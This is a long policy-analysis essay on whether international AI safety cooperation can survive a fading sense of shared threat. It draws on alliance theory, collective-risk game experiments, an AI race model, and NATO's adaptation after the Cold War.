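# Will international AI safety cooperation survive a fading sense of shared threat?

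## Why a shared danger might hold cooperation together

International cooperation on AI safety is the work that governments, AI companies and researchers in different countries do together to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of this work is joint testing. The American and British AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, have run a testing exercise together. Some of it is setting common standards, so that people in one country can interpret test results from another. Governments can also agree to warn each other of serious AI incidents, or to limit what anyone builds or deploys. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to one small limit, that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

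Some of these activities take more effort than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties state common views and act in parallel, from collaboration, in which they carry out a task together. The ministerial statement that 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul is coordination, and the joint testing exercise is collaboration. A government can keep up coordination for years with almost no effort, so continued coordination is weak evidence that anyone still worries about the danger.

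Much of this cooperation developed during a period of alarm, through the AI summits and safety institutes that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Whether it can outlast the alarm depends on what held it together. One possible answer is a shared threat, meaning a danger that several actors each believe could seriously harm them. A threat's salience, the amount of attention that decision-makers and the public give it, can change even if the danger stays the same.

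Without some such pressure, each party has a reason to leave the work of safety to others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, compares AI safety to a stable climate or a low risk of world war: nobody can shut others out of the benefit, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. A company that holds back a model for more testing bears the whole loss from the delay, while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from the lower risk. If every company and government reasons this way, together they do less than they would all prefer. The exception is what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from the good to supply it whatever the others do. A great power might be in that position with AI safety, though the paper warns that great powers acting separately could still feed a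 race.

Cooperation between rivals carries further risks, which a sense of common danger has to outweigh. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety techniques also make models more useful, so joint research could help a rival catch up. Tests of what models know about biological or nuclear weapons involve official secrets, and a hostile partner could plant a backdoor in jointly built software.

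### Balance of threat

Political scientists have studied that pressure mostly in military alliances. In the older account, balance-of-power theory, weaker states join forces against the strongest one. Walt studied the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and argued in *The origins of alliances* (1987) that states instead join forces against whichever state threatens them most. In *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), he found the same pattern in the choices of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. In this balance-of-threat theory, the level of threat depends on a state's power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions.

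The Cold War shows why the difference between power and threat matters. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%. If states balanced against power alone, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan should have leaned towards the Soviet Union. Instead they allied with the United States. Walt's explanation, as summarised in *Alliances* (Duffield, 2012), is that the Soviet Union was nearer to them, had massive ground forces and professed a hostile ideology. Power alone also doesn't easily explain the coalition against Germany in the Second World War, which outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1.

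The theory's weakness is its fourth source of threat, perceived intentions. An outsider can measure power, distance and weaponry, at least roughly. But perceived intentions are beliefs, and an analyst who infers them from the existence of the alliance will find the theory confirmed every time. Duffield adds that whom a state regards as aggressive may depend as much on domestic politics and ideology as on anything the other side does. Still, including beliefs makes the theory useful here, because it allows for an alliance to weaken through a change of opinion even if no army has shrunk.

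### Why alliances collapse, and why some last

Walt (1997), in *Why alliances endure or collapse*, applied the theory to what happens after the threat changes. Membership limits a state's freedom of action, so a state that no longer needs its allies has a reason to leave. It may stop needing them because the enemy has weakened, because the allies now see the enemy as less hostile, or because the state has become strong enough to cope alone. Alliances formed to attack another state are especially short-lived. Prussia's pact with Italy in 1866 lasted a few weeks, and Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece turned on each other soon after beating Turkey in 1913.

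Walt's other causes of collapse don't require the threat to change. Members may come to doubt their partners' ability or willingness to help. A revolution may bring in leaders who hate the old regime's friends. Ties of common ancestry or ideology may weaken. Or politicians may find that attacking the alliance wins them support at home, as in New Zealand in 1985–86, when the government closed its ports to American warships unless they were certified to carry no nuclear weapons. Walt observes that politicians tend to attack an alliance when their country risks little by it. France could leave NATO's integrated command in the 1960s and free-ride, because the American commitment to the rest of Europe still protected it.

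On the other side of the ledger, Walt lists five things that keep an alliance going:

- a dominant member that pays more than its share or punishes defectors
- fear that dropping one commitment will make a state's other commitments look doubtful
- domestic groups with a stake in the alliance
- institutionalisation, meaning standing organisations and settled rules for reaching decisions
- a sense among the members that they belong to one political community, which Walt considers extremely rare

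Most alliances end. Duffield counts about 263 defensive alliances between 1815 and 2003, with a mean life of 13.4 years and a standard deviation nearly as large. Those formed between 1815 and 1865 lasted 8.7 years on average, and those formed between 1945 and 1995 lasted 17.7 years. The second average will rise because many of those alliances were still in force when the count ended.

The collapse of the Soviet Union tested two competing explanations of what holds an alliance together. Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and threat, predicted that an alliance would end once the threat was gone. John Mearsheimer in 1990 and Kenneth Waltz in 1993 argued that NATO would not last long. In Duffield's account of the argument, NATO would soon become ineffectual even if it still existed on paper.

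A headquarters, a trained staff and a tested way of making decisions are harder to create than to keep. Institutionalists therefore predict that members will hold on to them when they are unsure what the next danger will be, especially if they can serve more than one purpose. Celeste Wallander developed this point into a theory of institutional assets. The staff also have careers to protect, so they will look for reasons to carry on.

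Realists accept that an institution can survive on paper after the threat fades, and institutionalists concede that no secretariat can hold together members whose interests have seriously diverged. They disagree over whether an institution can sustain cooperation once the threat has gone, or only delay its end. The alliance record can't easily settle this. Of the 41 defensive alliances in Duffield's data whose founding agreements set up a permanent bureaucracy, 36 date from after the Second World War, when alliances also began to last longer. That fits the institutionalist view, but frightened states may also build stronger organisations, as Duffield acknowledges. The original threat could then explain both the bureaucracy and the alliance's long life.

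Evidence from individual alliances is also mixed. The alliance between Australia, New Zealand and the United States has lasted for decades with very little institutional structure. ASPI Strategist's *ANZUS in the age of disruption* calls it "under-institutionalised" and attributes its durability to American leadership, its value as a symbol of resolve, and shared identity. Walt cautioned against drawing optimistic lessons from NATO, since few alliances have ever had institutions like NATO's.

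If the institutionalists are even partly right, what members build while they are frightened matters more than how long the fear lasts. A laboratory with trained testers and legal access to models leaves them something to maintain, which a communiqué does not.

### Three kinds of danger

The discussion so far concerns adversary threats, which come from an outside rival. AI safety cooperation mostly addresses a common hazard, a danger that can harm every party, including those who create it. This danger comes from accidents, misuse or loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system). A third kind of fear is members' fear of one another. The United States and China may each fear that the other will gain a military advantage from AI, whether or not either worries about accidents.

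Duffield's *International Security Institutions* sorts institutions along nearly these lines. It classes alliances and export controls as "exclusive" because they protect members against outsiders, and arms control treaties as "inclusive" because they protect members against each other. Walt draws the same distinction, so he does not count the 1972 American–Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea as an alliance. A common hazard fits neither category well. Duffield limits international security to intentional, politically motivated violence, which excludes laboratory accidents.

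Duffield also distinguishes operative rules, which govern what states do every day, from contingent rules, which say what they must do if some event occurs. An alliance rests on a contingent rule that members must help any member that comes under attack. Limits on AI development would be operative, and a government could break them at any time. An incident channel, an agreed line for warning another government about a serious AI event, is closer to a contingent rule. It may sit unused for years, so nobody will know whether it works until a government needs it.

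In practice the three dangers overlap. If several friendly governments test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, they are dealing with a common hazard. If they also keep the results from China, they are cooperating against an adversary too. This affects how long cooperation lasts, because concern about each danger can fade separately. A government may lose interest in accidents while its fear of a rival grows, and the same meetings may continue for a different reason.

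So the alliance findings carry over only in part. The biggest difference is that members of an AI safety arrangement make the danger themselves. A trusted ally that enlarges its army usually makes its partners safer, but a member that trains a much stronger frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) may increase the hazard for everybody, itself included. Reducing that hazard may mean holding back something profitable, whereas allies respond to an adversary by building more.

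States also have less to lose by leaving an AI safety arrangement. Quitting an alliance normally puts a state's protection at risk, but a state that quits an AI safety arrangement still benefits from whatever care the others take. France's comfortable position in the 1960s was unusual for an ally, but it would be normal for a state that left an AI safety arrangement.

Neorealists, who stress that states live without any authority above them, argue that rivalry leads states to avoid even beneficial agreements when a competitor would gain more. Duffield thinks they exaggerate, partly because a common enemy can override such worries. An AI accident would probably not do this as reliably as an army on the border. Duffield also argues that some agreements make all sides safer without shifting the balance between them, as limits on military exercises can, and this argument applies better to AI.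 Bucknall and colleagues look for the AI equivalent of such agreements and consider verification methods and shared protocols the most promising subjects. They cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

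Several of Walt's mechanisms don't depend on a shared enemy. Domestic politics can wreck an AI agreement as it can an alliance, a dominant member can keep one going, and keeping a trained staff costs less than assembling one again.

### How a sense of danger falls

For a common hazard, the perceived danger can fall by four routes, and only one of them is straightforwardly good news.

The danger itself may shrink. Better methods of controlling AI systems could make some kinds of accident very unlikely. Members would then be right to spend less on preventing them, and an institution that ended for this reason would not have failed.

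Safeguards that work may hide the danger. For example, if decades pass without an unauthorised detonation, we can't tell from the record whether permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, prevented one or nobody would ever have tried. Members who take the absence of incidents as proof of safety may remove the safeguards responsible for it.

Public attention to a danger may fade even if the danger does not shrink. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, observed that Americans seldom concentrate on one domestic problem for long, even when it persists and matters a great deal. Downs called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. In the first, the problem exists and may worry specialists, but the public has not noticed it. In the second, the public discovers it with alarm and becomes euphoric about solving it. In the third, people realise what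 significant progress would cost. Interest gradually declines in the fourth, and in the fifth, the "post-problem" stage, the issue gets only occasional attention.

Governments have limited time to act on such a wave of public concern. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of the idea, found that organisational activity peaks at the height of public concern or immediately after it. Downs was writing about domestic issues in one country, where a single legislature can create an agency. Agreement among several governments usually takes longer, so the third stage could arrive before they have built anything. But Downs also expected institutions founded during the enthusiasm to last and keep having some effect after public attention moved on, which is close to the institutionalist view of alliances.

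Finally, a government may still consider AI as risky as it did two years earlier but decide that economic growth, or a lead over a rival, now matters more. This change in priorities can have the same effect on budgets and meetings as a lower estimate of the risk.

The four routes are hard to tell apart from outside because each produces fewer meetings and blander statements. Safety tests and near misses help distinguish them. If models keep failing safety tests while ministers stop attending meetings, the danger has not shrunk. The routes also differ in how easily they reverse. A frightening incident can bring back lost attention within days, but it should move a government less if that government had already accepted the risk to get something it wanted.

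### Four outcomes for an institution

When the sense of danger falls, an institution founded on it can go one of four ways:

- It keeps its purpose, and still has the staff, money and access to do the work for which its members created it.
- It takes a new purpose, as members turn its people and procedures to a different problem.
- It becomes an empty shell, which still exists on paper but does little of its original work and has found no other.
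- It ends, because the members dissolve it or walk away.

Realists expect an institution to end or become a shell once the shared threat fades, while institutionalists expect it to keep its purpose or find a new one. Counting survivors can't decide between them, because a shell also survives. A new purpose is also harder to judge for an AI body than for an alliance. If a body set up to study loss of control turns to promoting national industry, its capabilities have survived, and an institutionalist could fairly count that as support, but people who still worry about loss of control have lost an institution that worked on it.

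Institutions that survive only in form are hard to spot. Walt compares an ageing alliance to Dorian Gray, whose face stayed young while his portrait decayed. If officials keep meeting and issuing communiqués on schedule, he writes, the alliance "may be dead long before anyone notices". Its members find out when one of them needs help. The equivalent evidence that an AI institution still works is whether its testers still see dangerous models before release, whether its warnings reach someone who can act on them, and whether any developer has ever delayed a model because of its findings.

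## What games and experiments show when the risk of loss falls

In a laboratory game, an experimenter can isolate the effect of a falling threat by lowering the risk of loss and keeping everything else the same. The alliance record doesn't allow this, because so much else changes when a war or a rivalry ends. Most of these experiments are about climate change, but the games are abstract enough to apply to any danger that a group can avert only by cooperating.

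### The collective-risk experiment

Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the standard game in 2008. Six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, a player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account. The players can't talk, but after every round they see how much each player gave. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, they keep whatever money they have left. If the account falls short, they have a fixed chance of losing all the money they have left.

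The experimenters set the risk of loss at 90% for some groups, 50% for others and 10% for the rest. Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues (2016) report in *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* that half of the groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, and the others came close. At 50% only one group in ten succeeded, and at 10% none did.

The payoffs explain much of this. A player who gives a fair share of the target, €20, is certain to keep the remaining €20 if the group succeeds. A player who gives nothing in a group that fails still has €40, but may lose it.

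| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Player gives a fair share and the group succeeds | Player gives nothing and the group fails (average) | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 50% |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 10% |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0% |

The break-even risk is therefore 50%. Below that, players do better on average if their group gives up than if it succeeds, so the groups at 10% risk weren't making a mistake when they declined to pay €120 to remove a one-in-ten chance of losing €240. Barrett (2012) found something similar in a theory of climate treaties, where they typically sustain only modest cuts in emissions if avoiding a catastrophe brings only a small net benefit.

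The failures at a 90% risk of loss are more troubling, since everyone in those groups would have gained from success. But contributing benefits a player only if the others also contribute enough. A player who expects them to fall short is better off giving nothing, however high the risk.

Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that perceiving a high risk is necessary but not sufficient for success. "Necessary" looks too strong, given another experiment in their review. In 2011, Tavoni and colleagues ran the game at 50% risk, with a computer making every player give €2 in each of the first three rounds. Half of these groups reached the target, compared with one in ten in Milinski's experiment at the same risk. When players could also make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to give, 70% of groups succeeded.

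The forced start may have helped by making continuing more worthwhile than giving up. After three rounds each player had already spent €6. Paying the remaining €14 left €20 for certain, while giving up left €17 on average, so the break-even risk had dropped from 50% to about 41%. Institutionalists similarly argue that an alliance's organisation is harder to create than to keep.

Cooperation also depends on who is in danger. Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2013) gave two players in each group €80 and the other four €20. When the rich players faced the higher risk, 75% of groups reached the target, compared with 13% when the poor players did. Only a few countries and companies can slow the development of frontier models, so widespread public fear may have little effect if those few feel safe.

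### When the risk drops midway

In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021) changed the risk of loss halfway through, whereas each group in Milinski's experiment faced the same risk throughout. They had 286 people in Spain play one round a day for 28 days, in new groups of six each day. Each player received 100 points a day, and each group had to contribute 300 in total to avoid the risk of loss. Some players faced a 90% risk for the first 14 days and a 60% risk for the last 14, and the rest faced the 60% risk first.

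At a 60% risk of loss, a player who gives nothing in a failing group keeps 40 points on average, while a player who gives a fair share in a group that succeeds keeps 50. Cooperation was therefore still worthwhile after the risk fell, so this experiment is a better guide than Milinski's to a danger that has receded but is still worth the effort to prevent.

Contributions did not collapse when the risk fell. On the first day at the lower risk, players gave an average of 49.3 points, while players who had spent two weeks at 60% were giving 46.7. Contributions then declined by about a third of a point a day. At that rate, the 2.6-point difference would disappear in roughly eight days.

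Szekely and colleagues attribute the delay to social norms, meaning rules that people follow because they expect others to follow them and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. Norms were stronger under the higher risk, according to a measure that combined the agreement, accuracy and specificity of players' expectations. The norms slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

Even a small drop in contributions can cause many more groups to fail when they need to reach a fixed target. Over the whole experiment, players gave an average of 52.2 points at high risk and 48.0 at low risk. Groups needed an average of 50 points per player, so 75% succeeded at high risk and only 48% at low risk.

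The reverse order, in which the risk rose from 60% to 90%, is a rough model of renewed alarm. Players immediately gave as much as those who had started at 90%, but only 67% of their groups reached the target, compared with 82% of the groups that started at 90%. Szekely and colleagues attribute the difference to norms being slow to change. The comparison isn't perfect, since they ran the two orders in separate sessions three months apart, and 20 people dropped out of one session and three out of the other.

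The researchers advise that enforcement may matter most when the risk is low, because norms are then weakening. This is difficult for governments, which usually find it easiest to agree on penalties while they are still frightened.

In theory, a gradual decline in cooperation can turn into a collapse. *Risk of collective failure provides an escape* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) models a population in which people copy whichever behaviour has the higher payoff. With no risk, cooperators die out however many there were at the start. With enough risk, cooperation sustains itself once the share of cooperators passes a minimum, and it settles at a level that rises with the risk. Lowering the risk therefore erodes cooperation slowly at first, but at some point the risk becomes too low to sustain it, and cooperation collapses even in a population full of cooperators.

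### An uncertain threshold

Players in these games know exactly how much they have to contribute, but nobody knows how much safety work would prevent a loss of control over AI, or at what level of capability the danger begins. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg separated this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about how much damage a catastrophe would do. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much they had to contribute to prevent the catastrophe, while uncertainty about the damage made little difference.

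A known threshold makes each contribution decisive. If the other five players have given $100 towards a target of $120, the sixth can avert the disaster by adding $20. That remains true even if the player doesn't know how much damage the disaster would do. But if the target could be anywhere within a wide range, another $20 only makes the disaster less likely.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which six players had $40 each and would lose 90% of what they had left if the group gave less than a target amount. Some groups knew that the target was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, with every amount equally likely. When the target is uncertain, joint expected earnings are highest if the group gives a total of about $107. At that point, giving another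 dollar costs the giver 50 cents in expected earnings and returns only about 8 cents, while the other five players gain about 42 cents in total. Purely selfish players would stop at a total of about $11.

Real players gave much more than that. Groups with the uncertain target gave $101 on average, compared with $119 for groups with a known target. But the groups with the uncertain target had a 42% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 90% for the others. They also pledged less than they had proposed and then gave less than they had pledged, a pattern familiar from climate summits.

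Better information helps only if it is precise. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested a prediction that cooperation should succeed when uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe is below a certain level and fail when it is above that level. When groups knew the threshold was 150, 80% avoided catastrophe. When they knew only that it was between 145 and 155, 40% did, and when the range was 140 to 160, none did.

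Hurlstone, White and Newell then tried warnings that narrowed the range halfway through the game. A warning that placed the target between $108 and $132 raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 42% to 61%, though with ten groups in each condition the difference could be due to chance. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, did not help. If AI resembles these games, a general statement that models are becoming dangerous will help less than an agreed test result that marks where the danger begins.

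Some evidence points the other way. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson (2025), in *Cooperation in the face of disaster*, ran a 20-round game with 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines. Each round carried some chance of a check, and a group of four that had contributed too little could lose all its earnings so far. When the required amount varied between 50 and 70 units instead of staying at 60, players gave more, and their groups' contributions moved towards 70. The range was fairly narrow, and players learned the required amount after every round, which may explain why they chose to be safe.

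The same experiment found no difference between a 10% and a 40% chance of a check in each round. This need not conflict with Milinski's result, because even a 10% chance per round adds up to an 88% chance of at least one check over 20 rounds, which is not a low risk. Groups also responded erratically to danger. Those that narrowly missed the required amount gave much less in the next round, before their contributions recovered. A near miss in AI might likewise fail to produce extra caution straight away.

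The uncertainty about AI is deeper than in most of these games because nobody can state the odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered most when players didn't even know the probabilities of different thresholds, but *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that other experiments found no significant effect from not knowing them. There may also be no sharp threshold. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) analyses games in which each contribution reduces the risk gradually, and finds that the shape of the decline strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible.

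If fear of a vague threshold can't hold an agreement together, its members need to create a penalty themselves. Hurlstone, White and Newell point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members threatened to restrict trade in the controlled substances with countries that didn't join. This gave countries a reason to join that didn't depend on how worried they were about ozone.

### A model of the AI race

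In the climate games, a player who contributes less only saves money, but an AI developer that skips safety work may also win a race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two teams competing for a large prize, supremacy in some area of AI. In each round, a team develops safely or unsafely. Safe development costs extra and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe development avoids that cost and proceeds at a higher speed, *s*. A team that always develops unsafely has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Teams also earn a little in each round, but an inspector may catch an unsafe team, which then loses that round's earnings.

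Some teams in the model are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others start safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Over time, teams imitate those that earn more.

When the prize is close and large, it dwarfs everything else, and the model becomes simple. Take the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe team needs as one unit. The average payoffs per round are then:

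- two safe teams get 1/2 each
- two unsafe teams get (1 − *p*)*s*/2 each
- an unsafe team racing a safe one gets (1 − *p*)*s*
- a safe team racing an unsafe one gets almost nothing

Safety is better for everyone when 1/2 is greater than (1 − *p*)*s*/2, so *p* must exceed 1 − 1/*s*. Safety spreads by imitation only if it does better than unsafe play against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This requires 1/2 to be greater than (1 − *p*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*s*/2, so *p* must exceed 1 − 1/(3*s*).

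If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. The payoffs at three levels of risk show what happens on either side of them:

| Disaster risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Better for all | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | Safe | Unsafe |
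| 90% | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 | Safe | Safe |

A fall in the risk from 90% to 60% is therefore enough to undo safe development, even though everyone would still be better off if the teams developed safely. Below 33%, the conflict disappears because racing is then better for all the teams in this model. Regulation helps only between the two thresholds.

The problem also changes within that range, at a risk of about 67%. Below that, a team does best by being unsafe even if its rival is safe. Between 67% and 78%, a team would prefer to be safe if it could count on its rival to be safe too. Inspections that let each side see what the other is doing might be enough in that narrow band, whereas at 60% the teams would also need penalties.

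More competitors make things worse. With five teams, the lower threshold stays the same, but the upper one rises from 0.78 to 0.94 because one unsafe team is enough to win the race.

Han and colleagues also let the disaster hit the safe team, which makes the model's hazard closer to a shared one. When the prize is close, the thresholds stay the same, because a safe team that is losing the race has almost nothing to lose. This result follows from the unrealistic assumption that the teams own nothing but their winnings, whereas a real catastrophe could destroy things that people valued long before the race began.

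Timing matters as well as danger. If the prize is far away, earnings from ordinary products matter more than winning, and safe teams do well at a 60% risk. An announcement that very powerful AI is near may therefore frighten governments but also persuade them that the race is worth winning.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a catastrophe would hit winner and loser alike, it cancels out of each side's decision about whether to move first. Each side then races as if the danger weren't there, however large it is. This seems right if the rival will deploy its system regardless, but the conclusion doesn't follow if one side's restraint makes the other's more likely, or if every additional deployment adds to the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues instead that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

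People may behave differently from these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of online participants chose between safe and unsafe development, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, and could see each other's progress. As the title indicates, players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. A government's caution may therefore depend on whether it thinks it is losing as well as on how dangerous it considers AI.

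### From the laboratory to governments

The players in these experiments were mostly students or paid volunteers. In the experiment by Hurlstone, White and Newell, they took home about $20 on average. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Governments have far more at stake and employ people to think about it, which should help them cooperate. But the officials who decide may not personally bear the loss, and they answer to voters and industries with other priorities.

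We therefore cannot infer the size of an effect among states from its size in the laboratory. The direction of an effect is more credible when it recurs across different games, as does the finding that wide uncertainty about a threshold harms cooperation. The finding that cooperation continues for a while after risk falls rests mainly on one experiment.

A more serious difference is that experimenters tell every player the same risk, while governments and companies disagree about the risk from AI, and some benefit from saying that it is low. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that in September 2026 President Trump was playing down calls for a slowdown while fears of an AI catastrophe were growing. It also notes that some people treat the danger of misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) as a reason for the United States to race ahead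 and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. No player in the climate games responds to danger this way, because getting ahead of the others brings no advantage.

The experiments also contain no lasting institution. Players can't hire inspectors or sign a treaty that penalizes members for leaving. The nearest equivalent is the norm that built up in Szekely's experiment, among strangers who met new partners every day and could punish each other only once, after the last contribution. None of these experiments tested whether a permanent staff or a penalty for leaving would have slowed the decline.

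## NATO, SEATO, the Warsaw Pact and CoCom after their threat changed

The end of the Cold War came closer than any laboratory game to testing the value of a permanent staff. NATO, the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and CoCom, a Western committee that restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc, had all grown out of the rivalry between the Soviet Union and the West. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and CoCom closed in 1994, while NATO took on new work and members. A fourth Cold War organisation, the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), had already closed in 1977.

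### Wallander's theory of institutional assets

In *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, Wallander (2000) accepted the institutionalists' point that an alliance takes less effort to keep than to create, but considered it incomplete. The Warsaw Pact had also taken great effort to build, and its members abandoned it. The argument is also hard to test, because an analyst can always infer from an institution's survival that its members valued it.

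Wallander's remedy was to examine an institution's assets, using a distinction from economics between specific and general ones. An asset is specific if it loses much of its value outside one relationship, place or purpose. American naval bases in the western Pacific were specific assets. They were useful against the Soviet Union, but after 1991 their value depended on whether a new rival, such as China, appeared in the same region. An aircraft carrier is more general because it can sail to wherever the next war is. Specific assets usually do their one job better than general assets would, but are harder to adapt to another.

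An institution's assets are its rules, norms and procedures. Wallander expected general assets to help with almost any new problem, and specific assets to help only with a problem that members still had. Whether specific assets stay useful therefore depends on the kind of problem members face. A deliberate threat comes from a state that is able and willing to attack or coerce others, and allies answer it with threats of their own. Instability and mistrust arise from nearby civil wars, or between states that mean no harm but can't be sure of each other. Massing tanks on a border does little to solve these problems and may make them worse. States instead need mediation, openness about their armed forces, and limits on acting alone.

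NATO had assets for both kinds of problem, because its founders were worried about Germany as well as the Soviet Union. They needed West German troops, but an independent German army frightened its neighbours. When West Germany joined in 1955, it agreed not to create a general staff, which in effect put its forces under NATO's supreme commander. Wallander sorted the alliance's assets into three groups:

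| Kind of asset | NATO's main examples in the Cold War | What members did with them in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| General | A standing council with a civilian staff, habits of consultation, a joint military headquarters, compatible equipment, shared logistics | Used them to run operations in Bosnia and Kosovo, and opened many of them to non-members |
| Specific to the Soviet threat | The Article 5 promise of mutual defence, plans for nuclear escalation, large forces close to the East German border, high readiness | Cut the forces, nuclear weapons and readiness, but kept Article 5 |
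| Specific to mistrust among members | Multinational commands, joint defence policy, civilian control of the military | Extended them to former Warsaw Pact countries |

The theory predicts that after 1990 NATO's members would shed the assets specific to the Soviet threat, put the general assets to new uses, and build their new activities on the assets they already had for managing mistrust. Wallander specified in advance that the theory would be wrong if NATO had survived by turning its anti-Soviet assets to new problems, if members had been unable to use its general assets for new tasks, or if its new activities did not draw at all on its older ways of managing mistrust.

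### What NATO did in the 1990s

The first prediction mostly held. The United States cut its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and European members cut theirs by more than 500,000. In 1990, NATO kept 70–90% of its units ready to fight within two days, but by 1999 it kept only 35–60% ready within thirty days. It also removed 80% of the shorter-range nuclear weapons it had deployed in Europe.

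However, adaptation can't explain how NATO survived the first few years after the Cold War. Officials told Wallander that it lasted until about 1993 on inertia and a general feeling that it must not disappear. It was unprepared for the war in Bosnia because it had only ever planned and practised for defence against an attack on its members. Many soldiers and politicians wanted to keep NATO limited to that role.

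NATO's members changed course because the United Nations was failing to protect Bosnian civilians, and no other organisation could run a large multinational military operation. NATO began enforcing a no-fly zone in 1993, carried out air strikes in 1994 and 1995, and sent a peacekeeping force after the Dayton peace agreement. The force's commanders came from an existing NATO headquarters. The alliance was much better prepared when it deployed in Kosovo in 1999.

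Many of the assets that proved useful were mundane. One was the "silence procedure", in which the secretary general's office circulates a proposal and goes ahead unless a government objects. Members had become reluctant to be the one to object, so most proposals passed. Another was a set of technical standards. One official said that without NATO "the nozzles would not fit", meaning one country's fuel hoses would not have connected to another's vehicles.

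NATO tried twice to include its former enemies, and joint work on practical tasks succeeded where a consultation forum had not. In 1991 it created a council where members and former Warsaw Pact states could talk. The newcomers soon saw that members settled everything among themselves first, and the council did little to satisfy them. In 1994 NATO started Partnership for Peace, in which non-members trained with NATO forces and later helped to plan the exercises. This required NATO to share procedures that it had kept secret from the same countries for forty years. The programme was far more popular than officials had expected, and some partners were soon serving alongside NATO troops in Bosnia.

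Wallander's evidence is limited to NATO documents and interviews with fifteen American officials and one analyst, nearly all of whom had worked on the policies in question. They had reason to think well of NATO, and Wallander interviewed no European officials, who might have disagreed. Wallander also acknowledges that a study of one surviving alliance can't show why others dissolved.

It is also hard to tell a general asset from a specific one before anybody has reused it. In 1992, many of NATO's own officers saw its joint headquarters as a means of fighting the Soviet army. Members didn't learn that it could do more until they tried. The same applies to an AI safety institute whose staff have so far tested models only for their knowledge of biological weapons. Their methods may or may not carry over to testing for loss of control, and nobody can tell which from the organisation chart.

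Article 5 fits poorly with the rest of the table. Wallander classifies it as specific to an external threat, which implies that members would let it lapse when that threat changed. They kept it, and the Central European countries that joined from 1999 wanted its protection.

### The threat returns

NATO pursued its new purpose furthest in Afghanistan. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, members invoked Article 5 for the only time in the alliance's history, and from 2003 NATO led the international force in Afghanistan. Russia's attacks on Ukraine later made defence against Russia NATO's main purpose again. NATO began stationing multinational battlegroups in Poland and the Baltic states after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and Finland and Sweden gave up decades of military non-alignment to join after the full-scale invasion in 2022.

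NATO members could keep the Article 5 promise at little cost and call on it at once, but the troops, stockpiles and readiness that made it credible were expensive to maintain and slow to restore. Members are still rebuilding what they cut in the 1990s. Those cuts were sensible if the threat had gone for good, but expensive if it had only receded.

According to *NATO 3.0* (Taussig, 2026), Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, calls the Cold War alliance "NATO 1.0". He uses "NATO 2.0" for the later alliance, which ran distant operations while European armies shrank. His "NATO 3.0" is meant to restore the first version, with Europeans responsible for most of their own conventional defence.

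By that standard, NATO in 2026 looks healthy in some respects. *NATO After Ankara* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, reports that the European members and Canada spent 19% more on defence in 2025 than in 2024. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* of July 2026, the leaders of all 32 members called their commitment to Article 5 "ironclad" and named Russia as a long-term threat. On December 1, NATO (2026) said that foreign ministers would discuss how to counter Russia's "campaign of hostile actions" at an upcoming meeting.

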